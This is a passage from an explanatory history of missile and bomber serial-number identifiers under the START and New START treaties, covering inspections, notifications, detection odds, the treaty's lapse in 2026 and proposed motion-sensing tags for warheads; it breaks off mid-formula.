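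American officials disagreed about who had conceded the point. The Washington Times (2009) reported that in November 2008 the outgoing administration of George W. Bush had sent Moscow a proposal for a successor to START that left out Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary of state who sent it, explained that Bush's team did not plan to limit missiles and bombers, so it didn't need to count every missile Russia built. "We didn't need the entire verification regime from START," she said. Obama's officials told Congress that they "got stuck" with this. DeSutter replied that the two countries had never agreed to her proposal, and that Obama's team could have added Votkinsk once it decided to limit missiles again. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, thought it was too late for Obama's team to renegotiate.

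News reports also differed on what Obama's team wanted. AFP reported that Washington pushed to extend the monitoring and Moscow refused. The Washington Times reported that the administration decided not to seek an agreement that would let the monitors stay. Both could be true if the Americans asked early in the talks and then gave up. They had given up by October 20, 2009, when the two governments signed documents on how the Americans would finish their work at Votkinsk.

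DeSutter was right that an offer nobody had accepted did not bind the next president. But the offer had shown Moscow, before the new talks began, that an American government could do without monitors at Votkinsk, which must have made it harder to persuade Russia to let them stay.

The United States also needed them less than before. In the 1980s the Soviet Union produced dozens of new missiles a year, but by the time of New START Russia was adding fewer than ten, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). By some estimates, Russia would struggle at this rate to keep as many deployed missiles as the treaty allowed, so it would have little reason to hide extra ones. One American inspector at Votkinsk recalled, "We could have months go by without inspecting a missile."

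The Congressional Research Service also pointed out that 15 years under START had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles. That advantage would shrink with time, because Americans would not see new missiles leave the factory.

### Sixteen months without inspections

The two governments tried to agree on a temporary arrangement to continue some of START's checks. Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill that would have preserved inspections, including those at Votkinsk, but the administration said legislation was unnecessary, The Washington Times reported. Inspections did not resume until early April 2011, 60 days after New START entered into force.

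From the day New START was signed, the two sides had to exchange diagrams of the sites inspectors could visit and give notice of missile launches. But the rules on identifiers and the exchange of data on weapons did not apply until the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011. The new records of missiles that left Votkinsk in the 14 months between the two treaties were therefore based only on what Russia declared. At fewer than ten a year, there would have been about a dozen of these missiles at most. They may have included a new type, the RS-24, since the commander of Russia's missile forces, Nikolai Solovtsov, had said Russia would start assembling and deploying it once START expired.

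### Where the numbers go

New START's rules for identifiers take up seven paragraphs in Part Two of the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*. As in START, the owner applies the identifier using its own technology, but the identifier no longer has to be a factory production number. The owner can choose any combination of letters and digits, as long as it is unique to one weapon and never changes.

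The number goes in the following places:

- On a missile kept in a canister, it goes on the first stage, with the same number on the canister.
- On a missile kept without a canister, whole or in separate stages, it goes on the first stage, with the same number on any container used for it.
- For a deployed missile, the owner must add another copy on the launcher. For ICBMs, the copy can also be near the launcher.
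- On a heavy bomber, it goes on the aircraft itself.

The Obama administration explained these rules to the Senate in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Inspectors need the copies because they often cannot see the first stage, which may be inside a canister, a silo or, for an American submarine missile, a loading tube. Each side decides how large its numbers are, but inspectors must be able to read them from wherever their escort tells them to stand. A side that wants to keep inspectors at a distance must therefore use larger numbers. For bombers, the United States planned to use their existing tail numbers.

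Unlike START, New START used the same number on the stage and the canister. The imaginary SS-25 in the previous section, which had K-417 on its canister and S-902 on its first stage, would have one number on both. The new treaty also dropped START's exception for older missiles. An inspector looking at a closed canister still could not check the stage inside.

The United States maintains, stores and transports its missiles in stages, and the treaty counts the first stage as the missile. The original number is therefore on the first stage itself, whereas the number visible on a Russian missile in a canister is a copy on the canister.

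| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons with identifiers | ICBMs of mobile types | Every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber |
| Type of number | Factory production number | Any non-repeating number the owner chooses |
| Placement | Canister, first stage or both, depending on the missile's age and storage | First stage, with copies on the canister or container and on or near the launcher; directly on a bomber |
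| Reporting | Changes within five days, with identifiers for mobile types | Changes within five days, with identifiers for all weapons; 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile leaves the factory |
| Factory presence | Permanent monitors at Votkinsk | None |

### Why the numbering spread to every weapon

The administration said the identifiers were meant to let inspectors confirm the information in the treaty database. This mattered more under New START than under START, which had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START counts the warheads actually on each missile, so two missiles of the same type can carry different numbers of warheads, and inspectors need to know which missile they are looking at.

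Numbering every missile and bomber also made the burden more equal. Under START, the only American missile with an identifier was the Peacekeeper, while Russia had to number its whole mobile missile force. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia pressed for looser rules on mobile missiles partly because the old ones affected only Russian forces. New START also required the United States to report numbers for its Minuteman missiles in silos, its Trident missiles on submarines and its bombers. A wish to equalize the burden would be consistent with Russia's complaint, but there is no direct evidence that negotiators widened the numbering for this reason.

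The change probably required little extra work from the United States. *Administrative Tools*, part of an Air Force instruction on START reporting, explains that the Air Force already used serial numbers to track treaty-limited items in its own database. A central office removed these numbers before sending notifications to the other side, because START did not require them.

### From the factory to the database

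Each side had to give the other its complete data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force, which meant by March 22, 2011. The data had to be correct as of February 5. After that, the two sides kept the database current by sending notifications, mostly through the same Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that START had used. The treaty's Protocol sets these deadlines:

| Event | When the owner must report it |
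|---|---|
| A solid-fuel missile leaves the factory | At least 48 hours before |
| A missile moves between declared facilities | Within five days of each change in the data |
| A missile goes into or comes out of a launcher | Within five days |
| A test launch uses up a missile | Within five days |
| The owner plans to convert or eliminate a weapon | At least 30 days before work starts |
| Conversion or elimination starts | Within five days |
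| Conversion or elimination ends | Within five days |
| Update of the whole database | Within 30 days of the end of each six-month period |

Conversion means altering a launcher or bomber so that it no longer counts toward the limits, for example by making a bomber unable to carry nuclear weapons. Elimination means making a weapon permanently unusable.

The Department of Defense text of the notification forms shows how the numbers link these events. Suppose Russia builds a missile with the number 5521. The factory notice gives the missile's number and type, the factory's coordinates and the date the missile will leave. When the missile moves from a storage site to a base, Russia reports both its departure and its arrival. When a crew loads it into a launcher, the base has one fewer non-deployed missile and one more deployed missile, and the form has separate spaces for the identifiers of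 each kind. If the crew later removes the missile for maintenance, both the missile and its empty launcher become non-deployed.

Every notification also has its own serial number and must cite any earlier notification about a related event. An American analyst could therefore trace 5521 back through the notifications to the factory. A missile found at a base without such a history would need an explanation.

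Bombers have different reporting rules because they travel so often. The database lists each bomber's home base separately from its current location, and only the home base matters for the limits. If a bomber visits another place for more than 24 hours, its owner must report the visit and the bomber's identifier, then report when it leaves. The United States must also give the identifiers of Trident missiles it transfers to or from Britain, and Russia must do the same for ICBMs it sends to its leased test range at Leninsk, in Kazakhstan.

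The reporting has some gaps. The 48-hour notice covers only solid-fuel missiles, so the United States would learn about a new liquid-fuel missile only afterward. The form for advance notice of a launch has no space for an identifier, although the later report of the database change does.

New START leaves a larger gap for mobile missiles on patrol. START limited where they could operate, but New START requires only that deployed launchers have a home base. According to the administration's analysis, they can go anywhere on field deployments, although the Congressional Research Service describes them as confined to their bases. The treaty's movement notifications don't cover ordinary patrols. American officials accepted this because patrols help the missiles survive an attack, and they considered that survivability stabilizing.

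The treaty forbids both governments from publishing the identifiers unless they agree to it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handles questions about the treaty. Outside researchers therefore cannot use the identifiers to check either side's numbers. The governments had agreed to share only with each other the missile histories that Fetter and Garwin had worried about revealing.

### The argument in the Senate

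The Senate held more than 20 hearings on New START and approved it on December 22, 2010, by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two-thirds. Senators were voting on the whole treaty, including its effects on missile defense and modernization, so the result is weak evidence of their views on serial numbers.

Republicans began objecting to the loss of Votkinsk before there was a treaty to vote on. Two weeks before START expired, Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona warned in a speech in the Congressional Record that "an extensive set of verification, notification, elimination and other confidence-building measures will expire." One Republican aide predicted to The Washington Times, "When Votkinsk goes away, Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles." Another argued, "You can't count mobile missiles from space." An aide to Kyl added that verification mattered more because Obama wanted deeper cuts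 than Bush had, which would make Russian compliance more important.

Kimball answered that the importance of losing Votkinsk "depends on what other monitoring mechanisms will be worked out." He mentioned inspections, data exchanges and intelligence on test flights. In December 2009, Brookings' *The End of START* had likewise called counting mobile missiles without Votkinsk "probably a soluble problem."

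In its 2010 analysis for the Senate, the administration argued that notifications and the database would help each side keep "an ongoing account" of the other's deployed and non-deployed forces while the treaty lasted. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, also pointed to the numbers on individual aircraft when she defended the rules for inspecting bombers, according to Inside Defense.

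The text of the treaty supports the critics' main point. Suppose Russia announces one missile leaving the Votkinsk factory and secretly ships a second a week later. Under START, American monitors at the factory gate could have checked both. Under New START, the 48-hour notice would tell the United States when to point its satellites at the factory for the first missile, but there would be no notice of the second. A satellite might photograph the second shipment by chance, but it could not read a serial number through the wall of a rail car. The treaty let inspectors visit bases, storage sites, repair plants and test ranges, but not the factory.

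The prediction of hundreds of missiles is much less convincing. At fewer than ten missiles a year, Russia would build fewer than 100 during the treaty's ten years, including the ones it declared. Hiding hundreds more would require a large increase in production, and American intelligence could notice the extra rocket motors, workers and shipments. But the production estimate came partly from the monitoring that had just ended, so it would become less reliable over time.

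Russia also had less reason to hide spare missiles than under START, which allowed only 250 non-deployed mobile ICBMs. New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, but it did not limit non-deployed missiles. Russia could legally build 50 spare missiles and keep them in declared storage. Counting missiles as they left the factory would therefore no longer check compliance with a particular limit, but it would still help the United States detect missiles missing from the database. The limit on launchers would restrict how many spares Russia could quickly put into service, unless it had hidden launchers too.

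DeSutter argued that Obama's team should have kept the monitoring at Votkinsk because the team had returned to limiting missiles. New START did limit missiles again, but only deployed ones, which weakens that argument.

The administration's claim holds for missiles that the owner declares. Each has a number from the factory to its destruction, including, for the first time, missiles in silos and on submarines. The rule applies to every ICBM regardless of how its owner launches it, so it also avoided a dispute over rail missiles. In April 2010 Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official, asked whether New START covered them, because its definition of a mobile launcher required a self-propelled vehicle and a rail car needs a locomotive. The Congressional Research Service concluded that a broader definition of an ICBM launcher would cover them.

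But a secret missile would produce no notifications, and its owner could still give it a copied number. Without their own list from Votkinsk, the Americans could check Russia's list only against what satellite images and inspections showed.

Extending the numbers to more weapons did little to make up for this. Satellites could already count silos and submarine tubes, and Russia's mobile missiles already had numbers under START. For mobile missiles, the hardest to count, the United States lost its monitors and the limits on where the missiles could patrol. In return, it received mainly earlier notice of when they would leave the factory. Checks on the mobile force would depend much more on what inspectors found at the bases.

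## What inspectors could verify with the numbers, 2011–2020

New START allowed each country 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Up to ten were Type One inspections, which covered bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Up to eight were Type Two inspections, which mainly covered depots, repair plants and other sites for non-deployed weapons. *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance, gives these quotas. Inspectors read identifiers on both types of inspection, but they could read the identifier of only one deployed missile per inspection at a missile base.

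START allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. The Congressional Research Service considers New START's 18 essentially equivalent, because a Type One inspection combined two visits that START kept separate, one to check a base's data and one to count warheads. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there would be almost twice as many inspections per facility as before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, quoted him and noted that the number of sites had fallen from 70 in four former Soviet republics to 35 in Russia. By those figures, the rate doubled if each Type One inspection counts as two, but otherwise rose from 0.4 inspections per site each year to about 0.5.

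### A Type One inspection

Suppose American inspectors want to visit a Russian base for mobile ICBMs. The United States gives at least 32 hours' notice that a team will land at one of two agreed airports, but doesn't name the base. The team has at most ten members, and at least two must speak Russian. Within four hours of landing, the team leader names the base in writing.

Russia then has one hour to stop movement at the base. Missiles, mobile launchers, and any container or closed vehicle big enough to hold a missile must stay there. Crews can't begin taking missiles off launchers or warheads off missiles. At a submarine base, the same rules would require submarines to stay in nearby waters and out of dry dock.

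START had required a base to bring its launchers back for an inspection. Under New START, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the escort instead had to tell the team leader how many of the base's deployed missiles were present. If fewer than half were there, the leader could inspect anyway, pick another site served by the same airport, or go home without using up an inspection. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers. A government therefore gained little by emptying a base before a visit, but up to half of its mobile missiles could be on patrol, where inspectors could not read their numbers.

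The escorts have 24 hours to get the team to the base, where they give a briefing of up to an hour. They provide a diagram of where everything is and a written list of how many missiles and launchers the base has and how many warheads are on each deployed missile. The team leader chooses one deployed missile for a warhead count and one shelter that Russia has declared empty. Russia can then move the launchers that the leader did not choose.

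Counting the warheads is the slow part. Russia may drive the missile elsewhere to open its nose, but the inspectors can keep it in sight all the way. Crews may prepare the front section out of view and cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors can still count them. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each inspector can then look for up to 15 minutes from no more than five meters away. If the escort says that an object on the missile is not a warhead, Russia has to convince the inspectors, and may choose to use a neutron detector to do so.

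Reading the identifier is much quicker. The escort shows the inspector where to stand, and the inspector reads the copy of the missile's number on or near the launcher. The database should list a missile with that number as deployed at this base. At a silo base, inspectors can also use a satellite navigation receiver to confirm they are at the silo they chose. A truck-mounted launcher has no fixed location, so the missile's number matters more at a mobile base.

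The team also has up to 24 hours to search the base's maintenance facility, where it can read the number on every non-deployed missile. It can look inside containers, vehicles and buildings big enough to hold one. In Russia, the minimum size was originally about 19.5 meters long and 1.95 meters wide. At American ICBM sites it was only 7 meters by 1.68, because the treaty counts an American missile's first stage as the missile. Inspectors measure a building's door first and don't go in if a missile could not fit through it.

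At an air base, the inspection team's leader chose up to three deployed bombers. The inspectors read the bombers' identifiers and counted the nuclear weapons on board. They would normally expect to find none, because neither country kept its bombers loaded from day to day.

After the inspection, the team leader and an escort sign a report in English and Russian. It records what the escort declared and what the inspectors saw, with any measurements. Each side can add comments to the report, and each keeps an original. Inspectors can't use cameras, but they can ask the escort to photograph an object that they and the escort still disagree about.

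### A Type Two inspection

A Type Two inspection began with the same notice, the same four hours to name a site and the same one-hour deadline for stopping movement. If the team named a missile depot, the escort told the inspectors how many missiles were there and showed them where. The inspectors then had 24 hours to read the number on every missile and check any containers big enough to hold another. They could also look into every canister the owner said was empty.

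An exception applied at test ranges, where inspectors could not read the number of a missile inside a silo or a soft-site launcher (a fixed launcher other than a silo), but could read the number of a missile on a mobile launcher. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* attributes this difference to the treaty's wording, which describes missiles as "in" silos but "on" trucks.

Inspectors had their best chance to see an original number, not a copy, where the owner destroyed missiles. They no longer watched the destruction, as they had under START, but could inspect the remains during a 30-day period afterward. The owner had to report the identifiers of destroyed solid-fuel missiles and, twice a year, collect the missiles so that the other side could see at least half of the year's total. Inspectors could then read the numbers directly from the first stages, but the owner still decided which missiles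 to destroy.

At bomber storage sites, inspectors could read every bomber's identifying number. Some of the bombers at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona were sealed against the weather, and their weapons bays had tamper-proof seals that showed whether anyone had opened them. Inspectors checked each of these bombers' numbers and looked for damage to the weapons bay seals. If a seal was broken, they could look inside the bay.

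| Inspection | Numbers that inspectors could read |
|---|---|
| Type One at a missile or submarine base | The deployed missile chosen for the warhead count, and every non-deployed missile on the site |
| Type One at an air base | The bombers chosen for inspection |
| Type Two at a depot, repair plant, loading site, training site or test range | Every non-deployed missile, except those in test silos and soft-site launchers |
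| Type Two where the owner destroys missiles | Every destroyed solid-fuel missile available for inspection |
| Type Two where the owner stores or converts bombers | Every bomber available for inspection |

In each case, the weapon had to be at the site when movement stopped.

### What a matching number shows

If inspectors read the number 5521 on a missile in a base's maintenance facility, and the database lists a non-deployed missile with that number there, they have good evidence that Russia has correctly reported the missile's location and non-deployed status. The match also supports the history in Russia's notifications, because after a false report of an earlier move, the database would probably list the missile somewhere else.

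The *Article-by-Article Analysis* calls the readings a way to "spot check" the declared identifiers. One match was weak evidence that the other entries were correct. But Russia did not know in advance which base the Americans would visit, so any false entry risked detection.

A match does not show that only one missile has the number 5521, or that Russia has listed every missile it owns. If the missile is in a closed canister, a match also doesn't show that the first stage inside has the same number. Once a year, though, Russian inspectors could ask to have an American submarine-launched missile taken out of its loading tube so that they could confirm its type.

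### Three ways to break the rules

If the database listed missile 5521 at a depot but inspectors found it at a base 1,000 kilometers away, a single reading of its identifier would reveal the discrepancy. Russia might not yet have broken the treaty, because it had five days to report a move. A notification with a plausible date would resolve the discrepancy. If none arrived, the Americans could ask about the specific missile, place and date in the treaty's commission.

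The numbers work well in this case because Russia has committed to one location for each missile. They work less well for deployed missiles. If missile 5521 were on a launcher, the inspectors would read its number only if they had chosen it for the warhead count.

**One number on two missiles.** Suppose instead that a secret factory builds a second missile and also marks it 5521. As under START, to detect the duplicate the Americans would have to find both missiles, or find one somewhere the database does not list it.

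The inspection rules made this difficult. Each country could carry out only one inspection at a time on the other's territory, so two American teams could not read numbers at two bases at once. One team could go straight from one site to another, but the escorts had 24 hours to get it there. If both missiles were on launchers at the same base, the inspectors would normally read only one of their numbers.

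A copied number would be most useful for hiding an extra deployed missile, since New START did not limit spares. But that missile would also need a launcher, which satellites could see when it was in the open, so the extra launcher would probably be easier to notice than the repeated number.

Inspectors could visit only the facilities listed in the treaty's records, including some that the inspected country had closed. Like tags, the numbers could not help them find an unnumbered missile that Russia hid anywhere else.

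The numbers would be more useful if Russia brought an undeclared missile to a declared site for repair. Inspectors searching the site could find one more missile than the escort had declared. If that missile had no number, this would itself violate the treaty, though Russia could avoid that by copying another missile's number.

A country with an extra missile could also move it before the inspectors arrived. Crews would have at least 32 hours to drive it away, but they wouldn't know which base the inspectors would choose. To be safe, they would have to remove any extra missiles from every base each time a team announced its arrival, up to 18 times a year. Satellite images might reveal the pattern. The rules also left a small gap, because inspectors could not stop or search a vehicle on the roads between separate parts of a base unless it drove into an inspection site.

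### The chance of finding a wrong record

This calculation is an illustration. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and has wrongly recorded 5 percent of them, or 20. The inspecting party uses all ten of its Type One inspections at missile bases, so it reads the numbers of ten deployed missiles in a year. If it picks them at random, Fetter and Garwin's formula gives the chance of finding at least one wrong record:

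1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

If only 1 percent of the records are wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. Repeating the inspections for nine years makes a large difference, as long as the same share of records stays wrong:

| Wrong records among 400 | Chance of finding one in a year (10 readings) | Chance in nine years (90 readings) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | 10% | 60% |
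| 1 | 2.5% | 20% |

The size of the force is realistic: Russia reported a combined total of 485 deployed missiles and bombers in March 2020. But inspectors can't pick from the whole force at random, because they must first choose a base and then one of the missiles present. If Russia kept the wrongly recorded missiles on patrol whenever inspectors came, they would have no chance of finding one at a base.

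The calculation also covers only errors that inspectors could find by reading the numbers. A copied number that matches the database would look correct, and a hidden missile is not among the 400.

Satellites can help inspectors choose better than at random. If all 20 wrong records belong to one base with 40 missiles, and satellite images show unusual activity there, a single visit has a 50 percent chance of finding a wrong record, which is better than ten random readings across the whole force. Satellites can also look for launchers and construction at sites that inspectors can't enter. The treaty banned interference with these satellites.

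Satellite images and inspections provide a check on notifications. If Russia reports that missile 5521 left a depot on Tuesday and reached a base on Friday, an image of the depot or a later inspection of the base could show that the report was false. One false report may also require others, since Russia would eventually have to account for the missile's next move, its launch or its destruction, and each additional false report could be exposed in the same way.

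The chance of detection needed depends on what a violation could achieve. Four wrongly recorded missiles would not change the balance between two forces of this size, so a 10 percent chance of finding one may be acceptable. The Obama administration judged the treaty by whether Russia could gain a military advantage before the United States noticed. In September 2010 Robert Gates, the defense secretary, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under New START. The administration's argument relied heavily on the United States' ability to respond by putting more warheads on its own missiles.

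### The inspection record to March 2020

Before inspections could begin, each side had to exhibit the weapons it had deployed but had not yet shown the other. Russia displayed its new mobile missile, the RS-24. The Americans could measure the missile and its canister, but they could not learn from the exhibition how many Russia had built.

The two countries had carried out a combined eight inspections by August 2011, according to the Arms Control Association. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that each completed all 18 of its inspections in the first year. In an interview session the magazine covered, Rose Gottemoeller, by then the State Department's acting arms control chief, said that the two sides had often inspected each other within days of each other. The State Department's *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* lists nine Type One and five Type Two inspections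 by the United States as of October 2012, and seven Type One and five Type Two by Russia. Both reached 18 again before the year ended.

The United States and Russia each used their full inspection quota in each of the treaty's first nine years, including after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service, each had made two more inspections in the tenth year when they suspended visits in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. That makes 164 inspections each, or 328 in total. In the nine full years, the Americans could have read the numbers of about 90 deployed missiles, or fewer if some Type One inspections were at air bases. They could read many more numbers on non-deployed missiles.

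By late April 2020 the two governments had exchanged 19,852 notifications, or about six a day, which shows that the system for updating the database was in constant use. The notifications covered many kinds of events, including bomber visits, so the total is not a count of missile movements.

The main public dispute was over American conversions. The United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines and altered some B-52 bombers so they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. It then stopped counting those tubes and bombers toward the limits. In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. The treaty required a country to demonstrate its method if the other side had doubts, but did not let the other side demand a different one. The United States insisted its methods were sufficient.

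The dispute mattered because the United States had reported exactly 800 launchers and bombers in September 2017, the most the treaty allowed. If even one of the disputed conversions did not count, the United States was over the limit. Identifiers could not settle the question. A tail number identifies a bomber but does not show whether it can still carry a nuclear weapon. Converted submarine tubes had no identifiers, because the treaty assigned them to missiles and bombers but not to launchers.

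The Congressional Research Service's account of compliance mentions no dispute over an identifier. This is only weak evidence that the numbers were always correct, because the commission could have corrected a wrong number without any public record. Its discussions were confidential, inspectors could not reveal what they had seen without both governments' consent, and the treaty kept the identifiers secret.

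The United States publicly raised no doubts about Russia's compliance during this period. In April 2021 the State Department certified that Russia was in compliance as of December 31, 2020, although it said it had raised questions about how Russia was carrying out the treaty. For the last nine months of 2020, it had to base that judgment on notifications, satellites and other intelligence, without new inspections. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that by the end of 2024 the United States could no longer certify Russia's compliance, because Russia had refused inspections and stopped sending the required notifications.

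## The end of New START and proposals to identify warheads, 2020–2026

New START was in force for 15 years, but inspectors read the unique identifiers for only about nine years. Inspections paused in March 2020 because of the coronavirus and never resumed. The two governments still agreed on February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, to extend it for five years. That was the longest extension the treaty allowed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

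By August 2022 Washington wanted inspections to resume, but Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt, complaining that sanctions and flight bans kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while Washington and its NATO allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

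Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits but stopped sending the data and notifications that kept the treaty database current. In response, the United States withheld its own half-yearly update in March 2023, and on June 1 it stopped telling Russia when American missiles and launchers changed status or location. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. Both countries continued to announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but those notices don't identify the individual missile.

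When New START expired on February 5, 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had received an update to the other's list of numbered weapons for about three years.

### Offers and talks since the expiry

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer covered only the limits, so accepting it would not by itself have restored inspections or the database. Donald Trump did not take it up. On the day the treaty expired he called for a "new, improved, and modernised Treaty," as quoted in Siasat's *Russia, US agree nuclear arms talks need to start soon*, and wanted China to join it. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

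Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he found an informal extension hard to imagine. Negotiations had still not begun in late September 2026, when he said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

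On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the wording modest and non-committal. It suggests that the three countries might eventually promise to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, the limit under New START. China might accept this because it is unlikely to exceed that number. But such a promise would not include inspections, so each country would have to check the others mostly by satellite.

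### What an outdated list can show

Russia's last full update described its forces in September 2022, and notifications kept the list current until the suspension. If the list placed missile 5521 at a depot in February 2023 and an American somehow read that number at a distant base in 2026, the most likely explanation would be that Russia moved the missile after it stopped reporting. While the database was current, the same discrepancy would have meant an unreported move or a copied number. An unknown number may now belong to a missile built since reporting stopped, and a missing number to one that Russia has launched or scrapped, so the United States can no longer tell from such discrepancies whether Russia is cheating.

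Suppose an owner moves a random fifth of its missiles to new sites each year and never moves any back. After three years, about 51 percent (0.8³) would still be at their listed sites, but the other side would not know which ones.

Some of the information lasts longer because New START's numbers were permanent. If a new treaty produced a new list, every number on the old one should either reappear or be explained. But now that the treaty has expired, neither country has to keep the numbers on its missiles, and weapons built since 2023 were never added to the shared record.

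Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers and spot mobile launchers in the open, but they can't show a missile's serial number or how many warheads it carries. Without inspectors to count warheads, either country could add more to its existing missiles with much less risk of discovery, which probably matters more than the loss of the serial numbers.

### Warheads without numbers

Warheads never had identifiers under New START. If inspectors counted three warheads on one missile in March and three on another in June, they could not tell whether they had seen the same three twice. This did not matter much, because the treaty limited only deployed warheads and the inspectors knew which missile they were inspecting. A deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

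New START did not count warheads in storage. Fox News cites expert estimates that the United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, with about 1,700 deployed on long-range weapons. That leaves about 2,300 on each side that no treaty has counted, including warheads for shorter-range weapons. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) cites an American estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these shorter-range warheads. When the Senate approved New START, it required the Obama administration to pursue limits on shorter-range weapons with Russia before seeking further cuts in long-range ones.

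A treaty limiting all warheads would face the same problem as one limiting mobile missiles, because inspectors could not add up counts from separate visits. Warheads are also much smaller than missiles, and satellites can't see into the bunkers where they are stored.

Tags would solve this, but countries have strong reasons to keep them off their warheads. The earlier concerns about missile tags, that they might interfere with the weapon or reveal its history, also apply to warheads. Attaching and reading a tag would also bring foreign inspectors close to a warhead whose design is secret.

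### A tag that stays off the weapon

Sandia National Laboratories had worked on this problem in its missile tag program. Its solution was the Buddy Tag, a briefcase-sized box that the owner would keep near a weapon without attaching it. Sabina Jordan, the lead engineer, presented the design in July 1991. According to her paper *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*, the box was to contain a motion sensor, a clock, a memory, a battery, a tamper detector and an identifier that the owner could not copy. Jordan intended the tag for missiles, but more than 20 years later Sandia and Princeton University adapted the idea to warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) describes that work.

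The inspecting party makes one tag for each weapon that the owner has declared, and the owner spreads the tags among its sites to match the weapons. If a weapon moves to another site, a tag has to go with it, but it can be any tag. An inspection would then run as follows:

1. The inspecting party names a site at short notice. From then on, neither weapons nor tags may enter or leave.
2. The owner sets out the site's tags and, if they are off between inspections, switches them on before a deadline.
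3. The inspectors arrive a day or two later. They check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened it and that it has not moved since the site was named.
4. They count the tags, then count the weapons by eye without touching them. If there are more weapons than tags, the owner has broken the treaty.

The inspectors never learn which tag goes with which weapon, so they can't follow a weapon from site to site. The tags can stay in a shielded room away from the weapons, which would ease fears that the tags might guide an attack.

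Fetter and Garwin had required a tag that nobody could secretly move from one weapon to another. The Buddy Tag drops this requirement for most of the year. The owner can move tags freely until the inspecting party names a site, after which the motion sensor detects any further movement.

### Why borrowed tags would not help

In an earlier presentation under the same title, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) imagined a country that declares 50 warheads but has 60, at two sites. Suppose there are 30 at each. The country has 50 tags, so if it divides them evenly, each site is five short. If the inspectors choose site A for inspection, the country needs to bring five more tags from site B, but moving them would set off their motion sensors.

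The owner could keep 30 tags at site A and 20 at site B. Site A would then pass, but site B would be ten short. However the owner divides the tags, the total shortage is ten, so the owner has to guess where the inspectors will not go.

A country with more sites is less likely to be caught by any one inspection. If it has ten sites and puts the whole shortage at one of them, a random inspection has a 10 percent chance of finding it, and ten such inspections have a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9^10). This assumes that inspectors see every warhead at the sites they visit and that the extra warheads are not at a secret site.

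Jordan later suggested leaving the tags off until an inspection, which would save power and avoid recording anything between inspections. Because a tag can't detect movement while it is off, the deadline for switching the tags on would have to be too short for one to be brought from another site. A helicopter flying at 250 kilometers an hour would need more than an hour to bring a tag 300 kilometers, so a one-hour deadline would be short enough if the nearest other site were that far away. It would be too long for sites only 100 kilometers apart.

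The weapons also have to stay in place, which the tags can't ensure. For missiles, Jordan proposed either placing monitors at the gates or naming a site for inspection just after a satellite had photographed it, so that inspectors could compare the photograph with what they found.

### Telling a theft from a passing truck

The tag has to detect a very gentle push without reacting to a missile truck driving past. Jordan's prototype measured acceleration in three directions with quartz sensors. A computer integrated each measurement twice to estimate the distance moved. It filtered out rapid vibrations and very slow changes, such as those caused by temperature, then combined the three directions into one signal. Tapping the box produced large accelerations but barely changed this signal, because the box stayed in place. A slight attempt to move the box set off the alarm.

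In laboratory tests, the sensor detected accelerations of 10 millionths of *g*, the acceleration of a falling object. Jordan then recorded disturbances in the field, including a 60,000-pound truck driving over a speed bump four feet from the sensor and a locomotive passing 12 feet away at 45 miles an hour. Both produced processed signals clearly weaker than one from a movement at 10 millionths of *g*. Military aircraft flying over had little effect. An earthquake strong enough to shift the box would cause an alarm, but seismic stations could confirm the earthquake.

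Jordan thought not even a government could move a tag gently enough to stay below that level. Her claim depends on how rough real journeys are. If a tag accelerates steadily for half a trip of duration *t* and slows down at the same rate for the other half, it covers a distance of

*d* = *a* × *t*² / 4

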